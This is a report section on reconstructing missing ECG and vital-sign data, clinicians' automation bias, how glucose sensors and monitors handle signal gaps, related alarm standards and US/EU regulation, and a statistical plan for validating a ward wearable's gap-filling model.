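
### Rebuilding part of an ECG

Reconstruction works better when some of the ECG was measured. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle, but a bedside monitor may record only one or two. Some of the missing leads can be calculated exactly from recorded ones, such as lead III, which is always lead II minus lead I. The chest leads, V1 to V6, have to be estimated.

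Lomoio and colleagues tested how much diagnostic information survives reconstruction by training a classifier on real 12-lead ECGs and running it on reconstructed ones. Leads reconstructed from lead II alone correlated well with the real ones (typically 0.91), but the classifier's AUROC for infarction (damage from a heart attack) fell from 0.924 on real ECGs to 0.823. This means it ranked a patient without an infarct above one with an infarct in 18% of pairs, instead of 8%. Measuring leads I and V1 as well raised the AUROC to 0.914, probably a much larger gain than a better model would have given.

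The learned model compares with a simple method much as it did for vital signs. From lead II alone, it clearly beat a linear filter, with an average AUROC of 0.843 against 0.787 over five diagnostic groups. With four measured leads, the learned model reached 0.908 and the filter 0.902, compared with 0.912 for real ECGs. The team calls the linear filter a strong and transparent alternative when four leads are available. No cardiologist read the reconstructions, and the team describes the software as a research prototype not intended for clinical use.

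*ImputeECG* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of gap-filling used for heart rate and glucose. Its model fills only the missing parts of an incomplete 12-lead ECG. One test imitated a common paper printout, which shows each lead for 2.5 of the 10 seconds recorded. A classifier's AUROC was 0.70 on these incomplete ECGs and 0.92 after filling, the same as on complete ones. Much of that gain may come from restoring the format the classifier was trained on, which was complete recordings. The study did not train a classifier on incomplete recordings for comparison.

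In a second test, which removed only short stretches, the AUROC was 0.919 before filling and 0.924 after, again the same as for the complete ECG. A score like this hardly changes if the model erases one premature beat, since most diagnoses are visible in the rest of the recording. The team warns that premature beats, signs of poor blood supply and other short events may be hard to recover if they lie entirely inside a gap. It calls for uncertainty estimates and safety tests for specific diseases.

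Checking a reconstruction against expert opinion is difficult when the experts disagree. *Reconstructing 12-Lead ECG from 3-Lead ECG using Variational Autoencoder* (2025) lists nine illustrative cases in which three physicians and a model identified the part of the heart affected by an infarct. The physicians all agreed in only one case, and the model gave a different answer in that case. In two others, one physician saw no infarct. The cases were not a random sample, but they show why a plan to have a doctor check reconstructions should specify what the check involves.

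### When software is wrong, do clinicians notice?

Research on other medical software suggests that clinicians often accept wrong output, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, from a few years ago, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Linear interpolation can build trust in the same way, because it is nearly right in most gaps.

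Newer experiments find smaller effects in the same direction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI feedback was correct and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, while students lost 9.6 when it was wrong. If those changes held elsewhere, the feedback would improve average accuracy unless the software was wrong in almost three-quarters of cases. This is a strong argument for using such tools, and for filling gaps too if average accuracy were the goal. But the students' accuracy fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease, even though it rose by 4.4 points overall. Filled gaps can likewise be accurate on average and still miss abnormal readings, as the straight line missed every fall in the oxygen example.

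Clinicians who doubt the software can still accept its errors. In an experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. However, the same paper cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten of them, but also clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a few errors. A ward could therefore err by treating filled-in values as measurements or by ignoring everything the software marks.

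Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the software on, whether or not its suggestion was correct, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

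The evidence on whether showing uncertainty changes what people do is indirect and mixed. The autism team plans to display how certain its model is, and cites earlier work in which such cues led to more appropriate trust. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. A general warning such as "estimates may be inaccurate" applies equally to every gap and is easy to forget, whereas an interval such as "115 ± 17 mg/dL" shows a nurse how uncertain one particular value is.

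None of these experiments used filled monitoring data. A filled heart rate may be harder to question than a diagnosis, because clinicians are used to reading charts as fact and nobody has asked them to agree or disagree with the value. It could also be easier to question, since a nurse can take a pulse in less than a minute. A suitable experiment would give nurses charts with the same gaps left blank, filled without a mark, or filled and marked, with or without an uncertainty interval. Some of the gaps would hide a known event. Researchers would count how often nurses decide to check the patient, separately for gaps with and without an event.

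### What a clinician needs in order to check a fill

Since the fill itself offers so little to go on, *marking* has to come first. A dashed line or a shaded band gives the reader at once the information that most of the cardiologists could not extract from the trace. The stored record needs the mark too, for the sake of any software that uses the numbers later. (What device rules require is a separate matter.) For the surgical patient whose pulse readings stopped at 2.30 and resumed at 3.10, the record might contain:

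| Time | Measured pulse | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 84 | – | Patch |
| 2.50 | – | 86 | Straight line, added at 3.10; patch had lost skin contact |
| 3.10 | 88 | – | Patch |

Keeping measured and estimated values in separate columns prevents anyone from mistaking one for the other and lets an analyst remove the estimates later. If the device delivers its stored readings at 4 p.m., the software can put them in the second column without deleting what staff saw at 3.10. For an ECG generated from PPG, the equivalent is to show the PPG beside it and label the ECG as generated on every printout.

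What staff should check depends on the reason for the gap. If the wireless link failed, they can look at the router or wait for the stored readings, but if the probe could not find a pulse, they should check the patient first. Software often can't tell these causes apart, in which case it should record the reason as "unknown". Staff should then respond as they would to the more dangerous cause until someone has looked.

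*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI assistance. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. Similarly, refitting a slipped finger sensor will usually improve the next hour of data more than any change to the model.

All of this depends on somebody having time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports widespread concern that clinicians rely on software most when they are hurried or overloaded. This is also when a ward is most likely to miss a deteriorating patient. Wearables add to the workload. Olsen (2026), in *Physicians’ wearable data use hampered by reimbursement, workflow barriers*, reports on an American Medical Association survey in which doctors saw potential benefits in wearable data, but few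 said that the data fitted into their clinical work. The survey concerned wearable data in general, and missing values can only make the problem worse.

Suppose a ward has 20 monitored patients, each with ten gaps a day longer than five minutes, and a nurse needs five minutes to visit a patient after a gap. Checking after each of these gaps would take almost 17 hours of nursing time a day, which no ward can spare. If only one gap per patient per day lasts over half an hour or has a worrying cause, and nurses check only those, the total drops to 100 minutes. A hospital that can't find even that much time shouldn't count on clinician oversight as a safeguard, and has a stronger case for leaving long gaps blank.

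A nurse can also learn more by visiting the patient during a gap than afterwards. During the gap, the nurse can take the pulse or measure the oxygen saturation with another probe and replace the estimate with a measurement. Once the signal has returned, the patient may look well whatever happened during the gap, and the nurse can only ask about it, examine the other recordings or look for after-effects. A prompt ten minutes into a gap is therefore more useful than a clearly marked fill an hour later.

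The thyroid review also recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the software's output and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the software led clinicians to abandon a correct judgement. For gaps, the record should include what the nurse found at the bedside. If nurses also visit after a small random sample of gaps that had worried nobody, their findings can serve as the double sampling needed in the oxygen example.

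## Devices in use: handling of gaps, validation and regulation

A nurse will know to check on a patient during a gap only if the device shows the gap. When a signal fails, some devices leave a blank, while others keep showing the last value, smooth over the loss, or recover the lost readings later from memory. Glucose sensor makers describe how their devices handle gaps in the most detail, because people with diabetes use the displayed numbers to decide how much insulin to take.

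### What a glucose sensor shows during a gap

Dexcom (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure in the user guide for its G7 15 Day sensor, which sends a reading every five minutes. A "Signal Loss" means the display has stopped receiving readings over Bluetooth. A "Brief Sensor Issue" means the sensor itself can't measure glucose, usually for less than three hours. In both cases the wearer gets no readings or glucose alerts, and Dexcom advises using a fingerstick meter for treatment decisions.

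The display does not go blank at once. According to Dexcom's *Why am I getting Signal Loss?*, the last reading stays on the screen for 10.5 minutes before a dash replaces it. This is LOCF with a time limit. After about 20 minutes without readings, the phone also sounds or vibrates. Suppose the connection fails when glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute:

| Minutes since last reading | True glucose (mg/dL) | Phone |
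|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 |
| 11 | 78 | Dash, then a Signal Loss message |
| 20 | 60 | Sound or vibration |

With a working connection, an alert set at 70 mg/dL would have sounded after 15 minutes. The Signal Loss alert comes five minutes later and doesn't indicate that glucose is low. A shorter delay would help here, but it would also disturb people whenever they left the phone in another room.

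Relatives can follow the readings on their own phones, where the app shows the age of the latest one, such as "3m ago". But their "No Data" notification is off in the example settings in Dexcom's guide. A parent who used those settings would have to open the app to find out that a child's readings had stopped.

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 works on a similar schedule. The *FreeStyle Libre3 Manual Del Usuario* describes a symbol that appears after five minutes without communication, and an alarm after 20 minutes if the wearer has switched it on.

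### Retrieved readings are measurements

When the connection returns, Dexcom's phone app can recover up to 24 hours of missed readings, and its watch app up to six hours. FreeStyle Libre 2 wearers can recover up to eight hours by scanning the sensor (Abbott, *How does scan to backfill work*). The Libre 3 sensor stores up to 14 days of data (Abbott, *User's Manual*, 2022), so the midnight losses seen with older Libre sensors should largely disappear.

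Both companies describe this as filling in the graph, which could be confused with imputation, but a retrieved reading is a measurement that arrived late, not an estimate. Retrieval works only if the sensor was measuring, so after a Brief Sensor Issue there are no readings to recover from the time when it could not measure.

Readings that arrive late can mislead a clinician who reviews them. Suppose glucose fell to 48 mg/dL at 3 a.m. while the phone was out of range. No alert could have sounded, but by breakfast the graph is complete and shows the low. A clinician who sees it two weeks later may conclude that the patient slept through an alarm, and make the alarm louder when the patient needs to keep the phone closer to the bed. Software can prevent this mistake by storing the time each reading arrived as well as the time the sensor took it.

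Few readings seem to go missing at the sensor itself. In Dexcom's study of 130 adults, sensors supplied 99.2% of the expected readings on the first day and 96.9% on the fifteenth, when about nine readings (45 minutes) were missing. These figures exclude Bluetooth failures, because the study collected data from loggers instead of phones, but in a separate study at least 99% of the available data reached each display. The figures also exclude sensors that had already stopped working, and about 26% failed before the end of the 15 days.

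### Ward wearables, bedside monitors and watches

Less public information is available about how other devices handle gaps. The recordings that researchers exported from the viQtor and ViSi Mobile contained gaps, as did those from the Fitbits in the study by Braem and colleagues, so these devices leave at least some missing data blank. Cardiotocography machines, by contrast, smooth over missing values before anyone sees the trace.

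A number on a bedside monitor can also be older than it looks. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the new edition of the international standard for pulse oximeters, defines the "data update period" as the interval at which the algorithm supplies new valid data. It distinguishes this from the screen's refresh interval, which is typically about one second. A monitor can therefore redraw the same saturation value ten times before the algorithm supplies a new one. Similarly, a heart rate reported for a one-minute interval may summarise 60 seconds of pulse signal or only ten, and the exported file rarely shows which.

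In these documents, neither Dexcom nor Abbott describes filling gaps with a learned model, and none of the ward studies reports a clinical display that does so. This is only weak evidence that no authorised monitor among these devices shows patients or nurses a learned model's reconstruction of lost readings, because manufacturers publish little about the processing between the raw signal and the displayed number. Dexcom's guide, for example, mentions an algorithm that detects faulty sensors and would have shut off 25 of the 131 sensors in Dexcom's study early, but it does not give the algorithm's rules. Accuracy studies compare the final number with a blood sample, so they don't show how that number was produced either.

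Analysis software is easier to inspect, but its limit for interpolating gaps, usually 30 to 45 minutes for glucose readings, can be ambiguous. If a sensor that records every five minutes misses eight readings in a row, 40 minutes of data are missing, but the readings on either side are 45 minutes apart. A program that fills gaps "shorter than 45 minutes" will fill this one if it counts the missing data, but leave it blank if it counts the time between readings. A trial report therefore needs to state both the limit and how gaps are measured.

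### Alarms when the signal is lost

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), or IEC 60601-1-8, is the general standard for alarms on medical equipment. It separates physiological alarm conditions, which arise from the patient, from technical ones, which arise from the equipment. A lost sensor signal would normally count as technical. The standard covers matters such as how alarms look and sound, but it does not specify which devices need alarms or what must trigger them. Standards for particular devices can specify both, and they take priority over the general standard. A standard for multifunction patient monitors, available from the Bureau of Indian Standards, leaves ECG, invasive blood pressure and pulse oximetry to their own standards. A hospital that wants to know how its monitor must respond to a lost heart rate may therefore have to consult several documents.

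Filling gaps can disable both technical and physiological alarms. If software passes filled values to the alarm system as ordinary readings, the system detects no missing data, and the technical alarm stays silent. A straight line between two normal heart rates can't set off a physiological alarm either. The safe design sends only measured values to the alarm system and keeps the technical alarm active until the sensor is measuring again.

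Retrospective filling can't replace the technical alarm, because it starts only when the signal returns. If a triggering event occurs during a gap, retrospective filling adds the rest of the gap to what IEC 60601-1-8 calls the alarm condition delay, the time from the triggering event until the system determines that an alarm condition exists.

If an alarm sounds at every gap, staff may stop listening. *A.1 General guidance*, the explanatory annex to the standard, names false alarms as the leading reason for switching alarms off, and treats both false and missed alarms as potentially hazardous. Its suggestions include a short delay to check that an alarm condition persists, and a symbol on the alarm system when an algorithm can't resolve the available data. Both measures would suit the one-minute gaps that are common on wards, and neither requires filling the gap.

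The new oximeter standard does not apply to secondary displays outside the patient's surroundings, so it may not cover a central dashboard or a nurse's phone, where staff see most of the readings from a ward wearable. The alarm standard does cover systems that pass alarms between devices. Each device in the chain must confirm that the alarm reached the next one; otherwise, a technical alarm must follow. This requirement helps ensure that alarms are delivered, but it doesn't prevent the dashboard from drawing a line through a gap in the trend.

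### What US rules require of glucose sensors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules on gaps for integrated glucose monitors, which can send their readings to other devices such as insulin pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) lists signal dropout as a health risk because it can leave people unable to make treatment decisions. Manufacturers must show that the sensor has no "clinically significant gaps" that would stop connected devices from working as intended. The regulation sets no limit in minutes. A sensible limit would depend on how the readings are used, since gaps must be much shorter for an insulin pump than for a monthly report.

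The label must also describe how often gaps occur and how long they last. A daily availability figure, such as the 96.9% in Dexcom's guide, gives only part of this information. Nine missing readings could be nine separate five-minute losses, which are easy to interpolate, or one 45-minute loss that hides an episode of low glucose.

The same regulation sets limits for accuracy. For example, more than 99% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL must be within 40% of the blood value. Across the whole measuring range, more than 87% must be within 20%. The lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must exceed the 99% and 87% limits, so a high share in a small study may not be enough.

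None of these requirements mentions filled values, and a manufacturer could meet them with poor ones. Suppose a sensor as accurate as the G7 15 Day fills 1% of its readings, and half of the fills are wrong by more than 40% while the rest are accurate. In Dexcom's study, 94.3% of readings were within 20% of the blood value, or within 20 mg/dL at low glucose. The bad fills would lower this to 93.9%, and would lower the share within 40% in the middle range from 99.7% to 99.2%. With about 10,500 independent readings, the lower confidence limit for the latter share would be just under 99.1%, which still passes. A rule intended to limit gaps could therefore reward a manufacturer for hiding them. Requiring a separate accuracy figure for filled values would remove that incentive.

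Software that reviews past glucose data faces lighter rules. eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system* places it in class I, the lowest-risk class, and exempts it from premarket notification, the usual way FDA reviews a device before sale. The software must not calculate doses or recommend treatment, but patients and clinicians use it to choose a treatment strategy. Values filled in by a learned model in a two-week report could therefore influence an insulin prescription without FDA having reviewed the software before sale.

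### Rules for AI in medical devices

FDA also has guidance for devices that contain trained models. In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, FDA asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant patient groups and plan for monitoring after release. Under its final guidance on planned changes, first issued in December 2024, a manufacturer can have future updates to a model authorised in advance. The manufacturer's plan specifies the changes, the tests each new version must pass and the possible effects on safety. Such a plan could cover retraining a heart-rate imputer on recordings from more hospitals, but not using the imputed values to trigger alarms, because that would give the device a new intended use. This guidance reflects FDA's current thinking and, unlike the glucose regulation, does not bind manufacturers.

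In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. An independent body has to assess devices in both classes before sale. The regulation also requires suitable alarms on devices that monitor a patient's clinical parameters. It applies whether the software fills gaps with a neural network or linear interpolation.

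How the EU's AI Act applies does depend on the method. A trained model in a device that needs independent assessment will generally count as high-risk AI, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Linear interpolation does not learn from data and would almost certainly fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 had them start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028 at the latest.

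Which rules apply depends largely on where the filling takes place and what the manufacturer says the product is for:

| Where the software fills the gap | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated glucose sensor | Special controls on gaps and accuracy | Medical Device Regulation |
| Ward heart-rate wearable | Usually FDA review before sale | Medical Device Regulation; AI Act later, if the model is trained |
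| Report on past glucose data | Class I, no premarket notification | Medical Device Regulation, if it informs treatment |
| Fitness watch or wellness app | Usually outside device regulation | Usually outside device regulation |
| Researcher's own analysis script | Usually outside device regulation | Usually outside device regulation |

Unreviewed fills can still affect patient care in the cases covered by the last two rows. The same watch can have an authorised feature for detecting atrial fibrillation and a heart-rate graph that counts as wellness. If the wearer shows a cardiologist a graph with unmarked fills, the cardiologist is relying on a processing step that no regulator has examined. Fills made by a research script can also affect care when a published trial that used them changes how doctors treat other patients.

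### A validation plan for a ward wearable

Suppose a company sells an optical pulse-rate armband for surgical wards and wants to add a learned model that fills gaps. Under the rules above, the company chooses most of the tests itself. Its plan should begin with a narrow *intended use*. For example, the software fills gaps of up to 15 minutes after the signal has returned, so that staff can review trends over at least two hours in adults recovering from surgery. Alarms and early warning scores use only measured values. If the company later wanted to fill gaps live, it would have to validate a forecasting model, with LOCF as the baseline to beat.

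In the first test, the company hides known values and compares the model's estimates with them. It takes the lengths and times of real gaps from the ward's own logs, notes which other signals disappeared with the pulse, and hides values in the same pattern in complete recordings from other patients. The company uses each patient's recordings for either training or testing, and at least one test hospital should have contributed no training data. Before seeing any results, the company decides how much smaller the model's average error must be than that of linear interpolation, perhaps two beats per minute. If the model falls short, the company should use linear interpolation, which staff can check by hand.

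That decision requires more than an overall average. The company needs separate errors for short and long gaps, for heart rates below 50 and above 130, and for groups such as patients with atrial fibrillation. It also needs separate errors by skin colour, because the armband uses light. The new oximeter standard requires manufacturers to include a more diverse group of participants and to check whether skin pigmentation biases the readings.

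Ameur (2026), in *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation*, observes that validation studies of glucose sensors rarely report missing readings or exclude them, and recommends stating the likely reason for the gaps and testing other assumptions about it. The paper's example is a 15-day study in which only 77.1% of the sensors lasted to the end. If the sensors that failed had also been less accurate, the published results would overstate the product's accuracy. An armband study has the same problem if restless or confused patients take the device off on the first day.

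Masking can't reveal what happens in real gaps, so some patients also need a second sensor. A portable ECG recorder with adhesive electrodes and its own memory is a good choice because it doesn't need the armband's Bluetooth link or a strong pulse in the skin. Movement can still disturb both devices, so the company should also report how often the ECG was unreadable. It should also compare the two devices while both are working. In atrial fibrillation, some heartbeats are too weak to produce a detectable pulse in the arm, so a difference between the devices is not always an error.

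### How many transients are enough?

The company now has to define what counts as a miss. Here, a transient is a heart rate above 130 beats per minute that lasts at least five minutes on the ECG during a gap in the armband's recording. A miss occurs if the software fills that gap with values that don't show the transient. A gap left blank is not a miss, because staff can see that they have no information. The company must also report the share of gaps left blank, because software that never filled a gap would have no misses.

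Suppose the true miss rate is p. If the transients are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the company needs enough transients that a perfect result would be unlikely at a rate of 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

It therefore needs 59 transients with no misses. With 58, if the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of a perfect result would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. A claim that the miss rate is below 1% would need 299 transients with no misses.

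Fifty-nine is the smallest number that can support the claim, and it gives a good product a poor chance of passing. If the software really misses 2% of transients, it will get through 59 without a miss only 30% of the time. Larger tests can allow a miss or two and still support the same claim:

| Transients tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
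|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |

The company has to choose a row before the study starts. If it began with 59, found a miss and then kept recruiting until it reached 93, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

Transients from the same patient also resemble one another. If each patient contributes m transients whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Three transients per patient and a correlation of 0.2 give a factor of 1.4, which raises the required number from 59 to 83. Each claim needs its own transients, so a company making the same claim for patients with and without atrial fibrillation needs at least 59 in each group.

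If 5% of gaps contain a transient, collecting 59 transients requires about 1,180 gaps, or 1,475 if the ECG is readable in only 80% of gaps. With two suitable gaps per patient per day, the study needs almost 740 patient-days of double monitoring. If only 2% of gaps contain a transient, it needs over 1,800 patient-days.

Linear interpolation misses every transient that begins and ends inside a gap, so it would almost certainly fail this test unless the software left most of the dangerous gaps blank. A learned model might do better if the armband's motion sensor keeps recording, but the masking tests give little reason to expect a miss rate below 5%. If the software fails, the company can still keep the narrow intended use and warn on the label that a normal-looking fill does not rule out a fast heart rate during the gap.

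### Silent trial and monitoring after release

Before nurses see any fills, the software should run in a *silent trial* on a working ward for several weeks. It processes live data and stores its output, while staff continue to see the usual blanks. This lets the company find faults that don't show up in archived recordings. For example, the software may fail to replace an estimate when the armband delivers the stored reading, or mix up two patients when they exchange devices. The company can also count how often the refusal rule leaves a gap blank on an ordinary night.

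A silent trial can't show how staff will react to filled values, because staff don't see them. To test this, wards could switch from blanks to marked fills at different times, in random order. Researchers could then compare how soon nurses check on patients who deteriorate during a gap in wards with marked fills and in wards with blanks. If marked fills make nurses slower to check, better accuracy on hidden values would not justify keeping them.

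After release, the hospital should track the lengths of the gaps, the share of each day made up of filled values, and the error on readings the software hides for testing. If 20% of gaps lasted more than five minutes during validation but 40% do after an armband update, the model is filling a different mix of gaps, even if its code hasn't changed. The plan should set limits in advance at which the software stops filling gaps and leaves them blank. A few patients each month should also wear the ECG recorder, because the hospital can't tell from hidden readings whether the contents of real gaps have changed.

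If the company tests every retrained version on the same transients, one is more likely to pass by luck. A model with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-transient test. If the company tries ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, which lowers that figure, but developers who know which transients the last version missed can tune the next one to those cases. Each version the company intends to release therefore needs a final test on transients its developers have not seen.
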